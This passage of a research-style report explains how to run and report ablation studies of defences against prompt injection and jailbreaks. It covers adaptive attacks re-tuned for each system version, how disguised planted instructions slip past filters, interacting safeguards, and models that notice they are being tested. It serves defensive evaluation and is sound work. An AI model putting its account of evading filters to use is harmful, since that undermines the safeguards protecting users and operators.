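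Both figures are correct. The 3-point effect shows what would happen to the assistant customers use today if the filter crashed or an attacker found a way round it. The 1-point effect shows how much the developer gained by building the filter. Papers that propose a new training method mostly make the second kind of claim, so they need the retrained version. Retraining can take a lot of computing power, and Lipton and Steinhardt accept that limits on it sometimes make an ablation impractical.

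In a neural network, later layers learn to work with the outputs of earlier ones. If a researcher sets one layer's outputs to zero in a finished network, the later layers receive values unlike any they received in training. Some of the resulting errors come from these unfamiliar values rather than from the loss of whatever the layer did. Replacing the outputs with their average over ordinary inputs usually causes fewer of these extra errors.

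### Keeping everything else equal

In an ablation, researchers attribute the whole difference in results between two versions of a system to the missing part, so nothing else should differ. But removing a part often changes other things too. If a new module adds ten million parameters to a classifier, the version without it is smaller and may do worse for that reason alone. The researchers can enlarge another part to restore the size. If a defence adds 1,000 steps of training, the version without it should get 1,000 more steps of ordinary training.

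The assistant's developer chose how strict to make the output filter while the other two safeguards were in place. Without the input filter, more attacks reach the output filter, and a stricter setting might be better. If the aim is to learn whether the input filter was worth building, keeping the old setting gives the full assistant an unfair advantage, so the developer should tune both versions with the same effort, using documents that are not in the test. If the aim is to learn what happens when the input filter fails in service, the developer should keep the old setting, since nobody would retune the assistant during an attack.

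Krishnamachari's guide recommends running ablations under the same conditions as the main result, with the same seeds and a confidence interval for each removal. It sets a minimum of about ten seeds for experiments with random variation. Testing under a single condition is risky because a part can help on average but do harm in rare, extreme cases. Each removal also adds another chance of a false positive, so Krishnamachari advises correcting for the number of comparisons. With three removals, the simplest correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by three.

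A component may matter even if removing it has no significant effect. Suppose the assistant also has a line in its standing instructions telling it to ignore commands in documents. The developer deletes the line, and the failure rate rises by 0.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 2.2. The line may be useless, or it may be preventing as many failures as the assistant still has. For claims that two versions perform equally well, Krishnamachari advises choosing in advance the largest difference one would accept as "the same" and checking that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 1 point, the upper end of this interval falls outside it, so the result doesn't justify deleting the line.

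### Gains from tuning and early stopping

Poor controls have led researchers to credit the wrong component. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues on published improvements in language modelling. The original papers credited new network designs, but the gains came from better tuning of settings. When Melis and colleagues tuned every design the same way, the plain LSTM, a network for processing sequences that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

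A similar mistake affected research on robustness itself. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) examined adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images. At some point in training, robust accuracy on new images starts to fall, even though the classifier is still improving on the images it trains on. An old remedy is early stopping, which means testing the classifier at intervals on images set aside from training and keeping the version with the best score. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training matched the gains of nearly all the newer methods proposed to improve it.

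In a hypothetical case, an old method reaches a robust accuracy of 52 per cent but falls to 46 by the end of training. A new method peaks at 53, and its inventors save the model at that point. They report a gain of 7 points if they compare it with the fully trained old model, but only 1 point if they also save the old model at its peak. The inventors may have seen the stopping rule as a routine detail, but it was part of their system. An ablation that removed the new method and kept the rule would have shown that the rule accounted for the other 6 points.

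Early stopping needs its own control, because a researcher who picks the best version of a model by its score on the test images has used the test to tune the model. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* reports that the curve for a separate validation set closely matched the one for the test set, so choosing the stopping point on the test set probably inflated the scores very little. Early stopping had also contributed to the performance of robust ImageNet models released by other researchers, so anyone using one as a baseline needs to know when its training stopped.

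Even a well-controlled ablation does not explain why a part helps. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network during training. The paper that introduced it said it works by reducing changes in the distribution of those values, but did not specify how to measure the changes. Other researchers repeated this explanation as fact, although later work suggests it may be wrong.

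Why a safeguard works matters because it affects how an attacker would respond. If the input filter works only by rejecting documents with invisible text, attackers will switch to visible text. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend examining individual errors as another way to understand a system. The assistant's developer could start with the documents whose attacks succeed only when the output filter is off.

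### Attacking each version afresh

In most ablations, the test stays the same while the system changes. Ablations that measure robustness to attack are an exception because the attacker has to start the search again for each version of the system, though the documents and the attacker's budget should stay the same.

This follows from the fact that attacks give only an upper bound on robustness. The measured score equals the true score plus a gap, which is the share of cases in which a better attack would have succeeded. Subtracting one version's score from the other's gives

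measured effect = true effect + gap(S) − gap(S without *i*)

The measured effect is right only if the two gaps are equal. The table shows how they can differ when the removed component is the assistant's input filter. Each score is the share of documents in which the assistant resists.

| Attack | Full assistant | Without the input filter | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible attack on each version | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
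| Ready-made attack on both | 99% | 82% | 17 points |
| Attack tuned to the full assistant, reused on both | 90% | 88% | 2 points |

The ready-made attack overstates the filter's effect because the filter detects the attack's familiar wording. As a result, the gap is 9 points for the full assistant and only 2 for the version without the filter. An attacker who reworded the instructions would get past the filter much more often.

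The tuned attack has the opposite fault. To get past the filter, the attacker disguised each instruction with odd spellings that the model often failed to understand. Without the filter, the attacker could write the instructions plainly and succeed more often, but the developer reused the disguised ones. The gap is then 8 points for the reduced assistant and zero for the full one, so the filter looks almost useless.

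A real example is MeanSparse, the runner-up on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which adds a component to the leading model. Under AutoAttack, the component seemed to add about 1.6 points. Under the attack that works around the component, that gain disappeared, and MeanSparse scored 0.6 points below the model without it. The component may not have done harm, though, because all these scores are upper bounds.

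Carlini and colleagues explain why in their advice on evaluating defences. Researchers developed and tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so there is a good chance that these attacks will do badly against a new one. The best attack against one model may be much worse against another. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask developers to remove combinations of components as well as single ones, and to argue why the techniques they combine are useful together.

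Two other items on the checklist are ablations that test the attack. Some defences contain a step, such as rounding the input, that blocks the calculation of gradients. Carlini and colleagues advise keeping that step, removing the rest of the defence, and checking that the attack succeeds. If the attack fails, the step may be blocking it without removing the model's weaknesses. For a defence that makes random choices, they advise fixing the choices at one value and checking that the attack succeeds. An attack that can't beat the fixed version is too weak to show what the randomness contributes.

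The assistant's developer can narrow the gaps further by sharing attacks between versions. After a fresh search against each version, the developer runs every successful document on all the other versions and counts a case as failed if any document for it works. This adds few runs, since the searches account for most of them. At 3,000 runs per adaptive round, the full assistant and its three reduced versions need up to 12,000 runs.

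### Two ablations on language models

In their June 2026 study of prompt-injection defences, He and colleagues in effect ablated their own defence by also testing Qwen3-4B without the training that teaches it to reason about the user's task. Under fixed attacks, the reasoning seems to add little more than 1 point, so a developer might drop it to save computing time. Under an adaptive attack, which revises its wording against the version being tested, the difference is 10 points.

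But the adaptive test had only 40 cases, so 10 points is a difference of four failures. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a 95 per cent interval of about −4 to 24 points for the effect of reasoning, so the study only hints that reasoning helps. The evidence for training on generated attacks instead of fixed ones is much stronger. That change lowered the adaptive attack's success rate by 32.5 points, with an interval of about 13 to 52. A case-by-case comparison could narrow both intervals.

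Conley and Chang ran a much larger test, comparing Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. Turning reasoning off lowered robustness by about 10 points on single prompts and about 45 in conversations. Because reasoning contributed more than four times as much against conversational attacks as against single-prompt attacks, an ablation result needs a stated threat model, just as a robustness score does.

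The Grok result is about a setting that the customer can change. It can't show how a model would behave if xAI had never trained it to reason, and outsiders don't know what else the setting alters. These limits matter to a researcher who wants to know whether reasoning makes models more robust, but not much to a customer choosing between the two settings.

### Choosing what to remove

An ablation study can show a part's contribution only if somebody thought of removing that part. Reviewers now often point out missing ablations. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) found that nearly half of the papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, from 2023 to 2025 had at least one review that mentioned ablations. In a sample of 50 papers whose reviewers had suggested specific ablations, 41 had authors who accepted the suggestions and added the ablations in their replies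 or in later versions.

Abramovich and Chechik built a benchmark to test whether language models can plan ablations. In the first task, which uses 83 papers, a model reads a paper up to the end of its methods section and proposes five ablations. A panel of three language models compares these with the ablations the paper's authors ran. In the second task, which uses 350 papers, the model reads a full submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the panel compares with the reviewers' suggestions.

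The best system, a single prompt to GPT-5.4, found 45 per cent of the expected ablations on average across the two tasks, and 33 per cent of its proposals matched an expected ablation. Letting the model work as an agent, with tools and several steps, did not help. These figures depend on the panel, whose agreement with human labels was only moderate (0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

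A proposed ablation that matches none in the paper could still be a good idea, so Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals from the first task. Of these, 58 matched an ablation in the paper, seven others were valuable, and 40 were neither. Ten doctoral students did better on the same task, with an F1 score of 0.66 compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. F1 combines the share of expected ablations found with the share of proposals that matched. However, the students could each choose one of 15 papers and may have picked subjects they knew.

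The models were better at proposing parts to remove than at proposing sensible replacements, and many of their replacements only varied a setting. For the document assistant, a model would probably suggest switching off each filter but might leave out a comparison with a filter that blocks at random. It might also overlook anything the developer did not describe as a component, as researchers proposing new training methods did with early stopping. The developer can reduce this risk by listing everything that differs between the assistant and the undefended model, including training time and tuned settings, before deciding what to remove.

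## When does removing one component at a time mislead?

A leave-one-out ablation measures what a part adds to a system when all the other parts are present. If the parts interact, the same part may add much more or much less in other combinations. A developer can therefore draw the wrong conclusion even after listing every part, removing each one in turn, and attacking every reduced version afresh.

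### Redundant and dependent safeguards

The table gives the attack success rate for two hypothetical assistants, each with safeguards A and B. The attack success rate here is the share of test documents whose planted instruction the assistant carries out.

| Safeguards switched on | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| A only | 5% | 50% |
| B only | 5% | 50% |
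| Both | 5% | 5% |

The first assistant's safeguards are redundant. They might be two filters that flag the same suspicious phrases. Removing either one leaves the rate at 5 per cent, so a leave-one-out ablation gives each an effect of zero. Yet together they lower the rate by 45 percentage points, and a developer who deleted both would lose that protection.

The second assistant's safeguards depend on each other. A might mark all text from a document as untrusted, and B might train the model to ignore instructions in marked text. Neither has any effect alone. Removing either raises the rate from 5 to 50 per cent, so each appears to have an effect of 45 points in the ablation. Together these effects add up to 90 points, twice the true improvement.

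The ablation still correctly shows whether the system needs a part when all the others are present. The first developer can drop one filter without weakening the system, but the second can't drop either. The results don't measure each part's share of the contribution to robustness.

### The interaction term and Shapley values

A full factorial design avoids this mistake by testing all 2^*k* combinations of *k* parts. With two safeguards, these are the four rows of the table. If the gain from a set of safeguards is how far it lowers the rate from the level with none, then

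interaction = gain from both − gain from A alone − gain from B alone

This is −45 points (45 − 45 − 45) for the redundant safeguards and +45 points (45 − 0 − 0) for the dependent ones. If the gains were additive, it would be zero.

A negative interaction doesn't always mean that two filters catch the same attacks. Suppose each filter independently stops half of the attacks that reach it. Either filter alone lowers the attack success rate from 50 to 25 per cent, and both together lower it to 12.5, so the interaction is −12.5 points. The second filter stops the same share of attacks as the first, but fewer attacks reach it.

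Developers who want a single figure for each part can use Shapley values, which come from game theory. The developer adds the parts one at a time, notes how much each part adds when it joins, and averages this over every possible order. *Compositional RL* (2026) groups the orders by the set S of parts already present, which gives

Shapley value of part *i* = sum over all sets S without *i* of [ |S|! (*k* − |S| − 1)! / *k*! ] × [gain(S with *i*) − gain(S)]

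Here |S| is the number of parts in S. The values always add up to the total gain, interchangeable parts get equal values, and a part that never changes anything gets zero.

Two safeguards can be added in only two orders. In the redundant case, whichever comes first adds 45 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 22.5. In the dependent case, the first adds nothing and the second adds 45, so each again averages 22.5. The Shapley values are therefore the same whether the developer can safely drop one safeguard or the defence needs both. The developer should print the full table of rates beside the Shapley values.

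The document assistant has three safeguards and therefore eight combinations. The two kinds of ablation already described covered six of them. Suppose the developer tests the other two and finds a failure rate of 14 per cent with only the training and 32 per cent with only the output filter:

| Safeguards switched on | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Input filter | 40% |
| Training | 14% |
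| Output filter | 32% |
| Input filter and training | 8% |
| Input filter and output filter | 12% |
| Training and output filter | 5% |
| All three | 2% |

The input filter lowers the rate by 20 points when it is added first, by 6 after the training, by 20 after the output filter and by 3 after both. The formula weights these reductions by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the filter's Shapley value is 12 points. The values for the training and the output filter are 28.5 and 17.5 points, and all three add up to the full 58-point improvement. The leave-one-out effects were 3, 10 and 6 points.

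Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Switching off one neuron barely changed the score, which made it look unimportant, but it had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. Cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, presumably because the neuron kept running and disrupted the rest of the network.

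### What the combinations cost

An adaptive round on the assistant takes up to 3,000 runs per version. The table shows the number of versions each design needs, counting the full system as one.

| Number of parts | Leave-one-out | Removing every part and every pair | All combinations | Attack runs for all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 24,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 | 96,000 |
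| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 | 3,072,000 |

Removing parts in pairs as well as one at a time would reveal the redundancy in the first assistant. It would miss redundancy among three filters if any one of them were enough on its own, because at least one would always remain.

A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the combinations, but its estimates can be very wrong when parts interact. Suppose the assistant's developer tests only the four versions with one or three safeguards. The two with the input filter fail 21 per cent of the time on average and the two without it 23 per cent, so the filter seems to contribute 2 points. Testing the other four versions instead would give an estimate of 22.5 points, and the average over all eight is 12.25. The two estimates differ because each half of the table mixes the input filter's effect with the interaction between the other two safeguards.

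Testing a larger fraction of the combinations can separate these effects. With five parts, a well-chosen set of 16 of the 32 possible versions gives the effect of each part and of each pairwise interaction, provided that no three parts interact. Krishnamachari suggests fractional designs when testing every combination would take too many resources. A developer who wants Shapley values can also sample the orders at random, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did with 1,000 of them. For ten safeguards, 20 random orders would need at most 182 versions.

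Measuring interactions may not always be worth this effort. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components of language-model agents, such as tool use, planning and memory. The study measured task performance, not robustness. On one set of questions, an agent with only tool use scored 0.233 on average, while the agent with all five components scored 0.177. But a model that added up five separate effects predicted the score of a left-out combination better than one that included pairwise interactions.

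Liu's conclusion that developers can judge the components independently seems too strong, because the pairwise model estimated 16 numbers from only 32 scores, and tool use had such a large effect that almost any model including it would fit well. Adding self-reflection to tool use also lowered the score by 0.072 on a small Llama model and raised it by 0.072 on a large one, though each figure comes from a single seed.

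### Published defences that interact

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that researchers have evaluated prompt-injection defences in isolation, without measuring what an input filter and an output monitor achieve together. For jailbreaks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak protection of its own. One was a guard model that classifies prompts and answers. The other six included a filter for unlikely text and a system that votes over scrambled copies of the prompt. An automated attack tried each of 100 harmful requests in three separate runs and succeeded at these rates:

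| | Other six off | Other six on |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model off | 74% | 57% |
| Guard model on | 3% | 2% |

Removing the other six safeguards from the full system raises the attack success rate by less than 1 point, although they lower it by 17 points when the guard model is off. They may partly duplicate the guard model, but the guard model also leaves few attacks for them to stop. In both rows, the six safeguards stop a little under a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The figure for the second row is very uncertain because it is based on a drop from nine successes to seven in 300 attempts.

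Testing safeguards separately can lead a developer to underestimate how often an attack will beat them in combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted a success rate of 47 per cent by counting the requests on which the attack had beaten every one of the six safeguards when each was tested separately. When they attacked the six together, the rate was 57 per cent.

Luck in the attack's search probably explains much of the gap. If two safeguards let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that passes both is

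*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The same formula can also be applied to two runs of one attack. With no safeguards, each run succeeded on about 74 per cent of requests and the correlation between runs was 0.62, so by the formula both runs would succeed on only 67 per cent. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore seem to lower the success rate by 7 points. For three of the four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked together, the predicted rates were 65 to 67 per cent, but the measured rates were 72 to 76 per cent.

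Because the runs are correlated, shared failures also don't by themselves show that two safeguards are redundant. No pair of safeguards failed on the same requests clearly more often than the attack's consistency across runs would produce, and much of that consistency arose because some requests were easier than others.

Combining the safeguards led to refusals of harmless requests that tests of single safeguards missed. When the seven safeguards were tested separately on 100 harmless requests, at least one led to a refusal on 60. The assembled system refused those 60 and 23 others. The results also depend on the attack. A second attack, with a thirtieth of the first's search budget, got past the guard model on 19 per cent of requests, compared with 3 per cent for the first.

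Research on image classifiers had found overlapping defences much earlier. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors of attacked images that different researchers had designed. The average change to an image needed to fool the system rose by only about 60 per cent and remained imperceptible. Images made to fool one detector often fooled another. Those made to fool Gong and colleagues' detector also fooled Feinman and colleagues' detector 96 per cent of the time, while the reverse happened 21 per cent of the time.

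In adversarial training, the benefit of one component can depend on another. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that earlier attempts to make models more robust by adding altered copies of the training images had failed, but that the method worked when combined with weight averaging, which averages a model's parameters over the course of training. Weight averaging depends less on the altered images, since *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) had found that it raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points on its own. Removing averaging from the combined method would therefore remove its own benefit and most of the benefit of the altered images, and a leave-one-out ablation would attribute both to averaging.

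### Protection that only blocks the attack's calculation

Some components seem protective because they interfere with a particular attack. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, scanned simulated language-model services and found 12 signs of jailbreaking on a service with no defences. A filter for known jailbreak phrases reduced the count to zero, and so did a set of usage limits without the filter. Maiorano had expected jailbreaks to pass the usage limits. He attributes such results to a limit of five requests per second, which cut off the scanner. An attacker who sent the same prompts more slowly might well succeed.

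With image classifiers, the interference is often mathematical. Colour-depth reduction, for example, blocks gradient attacks by rounding the colour values. Xu and colleagues proposed this defence and another that smooths the image, and reported that the defences prevented 84 to 100 per cent of ready-made attacks. In an ablation using those attacks, removing the rounding would have a large effect.

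The Berkeley team wrote an attack that restarted from different points and repeatedly checked whether the altered photograph still fooled the classifier after rounding. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 photograph tested. The average change, on a scale that combines the changes to all the colour values, was 0.945 with rounding and 0.214 without. Spread evenly, these changes would shift each colour value by about four steps out of 255 with rounding and about one step without.

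Even this result probably overstates the protection. The team also attacked a detector that compares the classifier's answers for the original photograph and for rounded and smoothed copies of it, and needed an average change of only 0.601. A photograph that gets past this detector must receive nearly the same answer with and without rounding, so it should usually fool the rounding defence too. The first attack therefore probably missed smaller changes that defeat rounding.

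A developer can check for this effect by giving the attacker more tries. Suppose that without a component, the attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time, however many tries the attacker has. With the component, it succeeds 2 per cent of the time after ten tries, 15 per cent after 100 and 38 per cent after 1,000. The component therefore lowers the success rate by 38 percentage points after ten tries, but by only 25 after 100 and 2 after 1,000. It protects against an attacker who stops at ten tries, but mainly delays a more persistent one.

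### What to put in place of a missing part

The value that replaces a missing part can itself cause failures. Suppose the assistant's input filter also sends the model a risk score from 0 to 100 for each document. To ablate the score, the developer fixes it at 0, and the failure rate rises from 2 to 12 per cent. But the model has learned to treat documents scored 0 as safe, so it treats malicious ones as safe too. With the score fixed at 35, the failure rate is only 5 per cent. At least 7 of the 10 added percentage points therefore came from setting the score to 0 rather than from losing the information it carried.

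Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects spoofing and deletion. They propose replacing a part's output with the constant that does the least damage, which they find by training. They compared this optimal ablation with the usual replacements on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences where the model must supply the right name.

| Replacement | What the later layers receive | Effect of optimal replacement as a share of this one's effect (median part) |
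|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero on every input | 11.1% |
| Mean | The part's average output | 33.0% |
| Resampled | The part's output on another, randomly chosen input | 17.7% |

For the median part, setting the output to zero made the part seem about nine times as important as optimal ablation did. Resampling was worse than using the mean, perhaps because an output from another sentence can carry specific information about the wrong name. The choice of method also changes which parts look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one from a more careful procedure that changed only the names in the sentence. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for setting the output to zero.

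Optimal ablation could mislead a developer who tests only on attacks. If part of the model detects planted instructions and every test document contains one, the best constant to replace the detector's output may be the value that means "planted instruction found". The ablated model would resist every attack, so the detector would look useless. Adding ordinary documents would reveal the problem, because the same constant would make the model ignore legitimate requests.

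### Reporting only the flattering ablations

The input filter contributes 20 points if it is added first, 3 points if it is added last, and 12 points if measured by its Shapley value. The assistant's developer can truthfully report any of these figures, but a company that sells the filter would have a reason to report only the 20 points. It could also choose the attack, metric or replacement value that gives the most favorable result.

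Selective reporting can also make useless parts look effective. Suppose a developer tests ten parts against four kinds of attack, and none of the parts does anything. If the 40 comparisons are independent and the developer uses the usual two-sided 5 per cent threshold, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one part will appear to help significantly. If the developer reported only that comparison, it would look like good evidence.

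This can happen without intent to deceive if researchers decide what to report after seeing the results. Krishnamachari advises choosing the main metric and analysis method before the experiment, then reporting every configuration tested, including the unfavourable ones.

A result based on too few runs can mislead. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their study of shared failures on Llama-2, which refuses harmful requests more readily than Vicuna. The correlation between two runs of the attack without safeguards was 0.504, and no pair of safeguards had a higher correlation, which agreed with the result on Vicuna. A third run lowered the average correlation between runs without safeguards to 0.304, and eight of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded that average. They published all three runs and judged the comparison inconclusive for Llama-2.

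## What must a report disclose for others to believe the result?

Readers of any robustness result didn't see the tests, so they depend on the developer to report what happened in them. For each way the result could have gone wrong, they need a fact that would let them notice. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had left out their third run on Llama-2, for example, readers would have had no reason to doubt the first two.

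Suppose the document assistant's developer publishes one sentence: "In testing, our assistant resisted 99 per cent of prompt-injection attacks." That could be true even if the developer tested a version with an extra filter that customers don't get, reported only the best of 50 trial versions, or used attacks that no longer work on any system.

### Test suites

| What the report should state | What could otherwise go unnoticed |
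|---|---|
| Exact version of the model and of each safeguard, with settings such as reasoning | Customers use a different system from the one tested |
| Threat model | The attacker in the tests knew less, or could do less, than a real one |
| Attacks used, whether testers revised them against this system, and tries per case | The attacks were too weak to find the failures |
| Number of cases, their source, and how many share a template | The 300 cases amount to only 30 |
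| Cases left out, with reasons | The developer dropped some failures |
| Whether the rate is per attempt or per case | A system that fails in 10 per cent of cases reports 1 per cent |
| The judge and its error rates | The judge's mistakes moved the score |
| Runs per case and a confidence interval | The result was luck |
| Score on ordinary tasks | The assistant refuses nearly everything |
| Number of versions tried on the suite | The developer published the luckiest one |
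| Who ran the tests and who paid for them | The tester gained from a good score |

A report must give the number of excluded tests and the reason for excluding them, so that readers can judge whether the exclusions distort the failure rate. Suppose 12 of the 300 tests end in a software error and the developer drops them. Three failures among the other 288 give a rate of about 1 per cent. But if the planted instruction caused the errors, for instance by sending the assistant into an endless loop, then all 12 arguably count as failures and the rate is 15 in 300, or 5 per cent.

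A report should name the company that ran the model as well as the one that made it, because the model's name alone doesn't identify the exact version. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, warns that different companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one company might store the model's parameters less precisely or accept only shorter inputs.

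The network also tells evaluators to adjust their prompts and settings on one set of test items and report the score on another. It suggests keeping 20 to 30 per cent of the items for the final score, though it calls this a rule of thumb. The same reasoning applies to a developer who adjusts the output filter after looking at the assistant's failures. If the developer used 210 to 240 of the 300 documents this way, only 60 to 90 remain as real tests. If the assistant had no failures on those, that would rule out failure rates above about 5 per cent with 60 documents or 3.3 per cent with 90, compared with 1 per cent with 300 unseen documents. The report has to identify the documents used for tuning, because "300 tests, no failures" would be accurate even if the developer had tuned the filter on most of them.

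*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a useful model for reporting how well an automatic judge grades answers. It sets a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. In its example of good practice, three experts regrade 192 of 1,920 answers, and the rank correlation between their grades and the judge's is about 0.8. This correlation is informative when answers are scored on a scale, but it isn't enough for a pass-or-fail test of robustness. A judge could rank all the answers from least to most harmful exactly as the experts do and still draw the line for "harmful" in a different place, so the failure rate could be wrong even with a perfect correlation. A robustness report therefore needs to give the share of harmful answers that the judge missed and the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flagged.

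Developers sometimes alter a published suite, and they need to describe the change. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which OpenAI changed a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to open-ended questions. OpenAI wanted to make the test harder and more realistic, but scores on the new version cannot be compared with published scores on the old one.

A model's output during a test may include text suggesting that the model is being tested. The network asks evaluators to report such text and discuss how it could affect the result. It adds that a model may have detected the test even if its output contains no such text.

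### Coverage

A coverage figure means little without its denominator, because the developer can change the percentage by redrawing the grid of harms and attack strategies. The best disclosure is therefore the grid itself, with the number of documents in each cell and the minimum for a cell to count as covered. For a figure based on neurons, the report must give the threshold, the layers and kinds of neuron counted, and how the tester combined outputs from different tokens. If the criterion compares outputs with their range in training, the report must also disclose the sample of training data that set the range.

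The report should list what the tests didn't cover, because a buyer will usually learn more from that than from the coverage percentage. A buyer who reads "We did not test instructions split into several pieces" knows what to try next, but can't work that out from "90 per cent coverage". The report should also say why each gap exists. The developer can fairly take a combination out of the denominator if it can't occur in the product, but not if the documents were expensive to write or nobody thought of the strategy until the tests were over.

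A report that claims higher coverage than an earlier one should recalculate the earlier figure on the new grid, because merging columns can raise coverage without any new tests.

### Ablations

The core of an ablation report is a table of every version tested and its failure rate, including versions with unremarkable results. The assistant's three safeguards can each be on or off, so the table has eight rows. Readers can then see how much the input filter helps with each combination of the other two safeguards, and the developer can't report only the most flattering figure.

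Readers of an ablation study need to know what replaced each removed part, whether the developer retrained or retuned the rest of the system, and how many seeds and runs the comparison used. If the study measures robustness to attack, the report must also disclose whether testers searched for new attacks against every version or reused old ones.

McCaslin and colleagues include ablations among their 28 criteria, and define them broadly as major variations in the test conditions that matter for safety, such as different levels of safeguards or different tools. A developer who ran none can still get full credit by explaining why, which seems sensible because readers then don't have to guess the reason. Their example of a good answer, however, leaves one gain unexplained. In it, an invented model scores 47.3 per cent under standard conditions and 52.6 per cent with additional scaffolding, the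 software that organises a model's work on a task. It scores 63.7 per cent when the testers also raise the limits on its resources and take the best of five answers. Because the testers made those last two changes together, readers can't tell which produced the extra 11.1 points without another result in which only the limits were raised.

### Plans, item-level results and outside tests

A reader who has all these facts still can't tell when the developer made the decisions. The assistant's pass mark of 1 per cent is meaningful only if the developer set it before testing. A developer who set it after counting three failures in 300 would already have known that the assistant would pass. Preregistration deals with this by recording a dated plan before the tests begin. The plan would fix the metric, the pass mark, the rule for excluding cases and the number of runs.

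Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, a report should likewise give the scores that would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and say whether the developer chose those scores before or after running the test. In their example, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, because human novices score 60 per cent.

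An adaptive attack is harder to plan, since the attacker chooses each step after seeing the last reply. The developer can still register the budget, the definition of success and the rule for stopping. Without a stopping rule, a developer who dislikes a result could end the attack early, or keep patching and retesting until an attack happens to fail. A developer could easily keep to a registered plan that runs only one old collection of injections, but the result would still be weak evidence of robustness.

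Released code shows exactly how the developer calculated the score, while a written description usually leaves out some details. The network advises evaluators to record the code's exact version identifier, the model version, the provider and the prompt templates. But rerunning the code repeats any mistakes in it, so released code is most useful to people who read it.

Results for each test item are often more useful than code, and easier to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. The first model's 95 per cent interval is 74 to 89, and the post concludes that because the two intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. That is right if a reader has only the two totals. With results for each question, the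 reader could make a paired comparison, which might reveal a difference that the totals don't show.

Transcripts, the full records of what a model read and did, can reveal kinds of failure that a score doesn't show. Princeton University researchers used them to check how customer-service agents followed rules, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model they tested. The final accuracy scores didn't show this. For the document assistant, transcripts would show whether it recognised and resisted an instruction or never read it.

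Tests by outsiders add the most credibility, but two different kinds are called replication. Rerunning the same attacks on the same system can catch errors and selective reporting, while writing new attacks tests the robustness claim itself. Croce and Hein did the latter when they re-tested published classifiers with AutoAttack. Most of the original figures may well have been honest reports of what weaker attacks found, and rerunning the original code would have confirmed them.

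### When secrecy is justified

ISED accepts three reasons for withholding details from a report: test items may contain dangerous information, attack methods may help malicious users, and published items may end up in training data and spoil the test. It suggests that evaluators instead describe how they built and checked the items, perhaps with made-up examples, and give fuller details to governments or to the developer who has to fix the fault. Public descriptions of the chemistry test DualChem roughly follow this approach. FedScoop reports the number of questions, their subjects and who wrote and reviewed them, and a researcher at Scale describes the sort of question involved, but the questions remain private.

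These reasons justify withholding test items and attacks, but not the number of cases, the attacker's budget, the overall success rate or the judge's error rates, which would help an attacker very little. Whether to publish a success rate for each named technique is harder to decide, because attackers could use it to choose where to start. A developer could group the techniques in the public report and give the detailed rates to a trusted outsider.

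Developers may also want to keep their safeguards secret, but the assistant's threat model assumes that the attacker knows how the safeguards work. If a general description of the input filter would let attackers get past it, the assistant isn't robust under that threat model.

If a developer has good reason to withhold details, McCaslin and colleagues ask for a statement from an independent party that has seen them, such as a government AI safety institute. How much this statement adds depends on what the party did. For example, it supports the result much more if the party ran the attack prompts itself and got the same success rate than if it only received the prompts.

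There is also a statistical check for leaked test items. ISED proposes holding back part of every dataset and comparing a system's score on the hidden part with its score on the public part. If the developer divided the cases at random, and the assistant fails 1 per cent of the public cases and 8 per cent of the hidden ones, leakage is a likely cause. According to ISED, the hidden part has to be large because developers can use the public items to generate similar training examples.

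### What the reporting schemes ask for

Several organisations have turned lists like this one into standards or checklists. None of the six in the table is specifically about robustness.

| Scheme | Written for | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | Automated benchmarks of language models and agents | Results for each item as well as averages, transcripts where possible, and suitably qualified claims |
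| The international network's best practice (July 2026) | Outside evaluators who run existing automated tests | Settings, provider, safeguards on or off, a judge checked against people, uncertainty, full logs |
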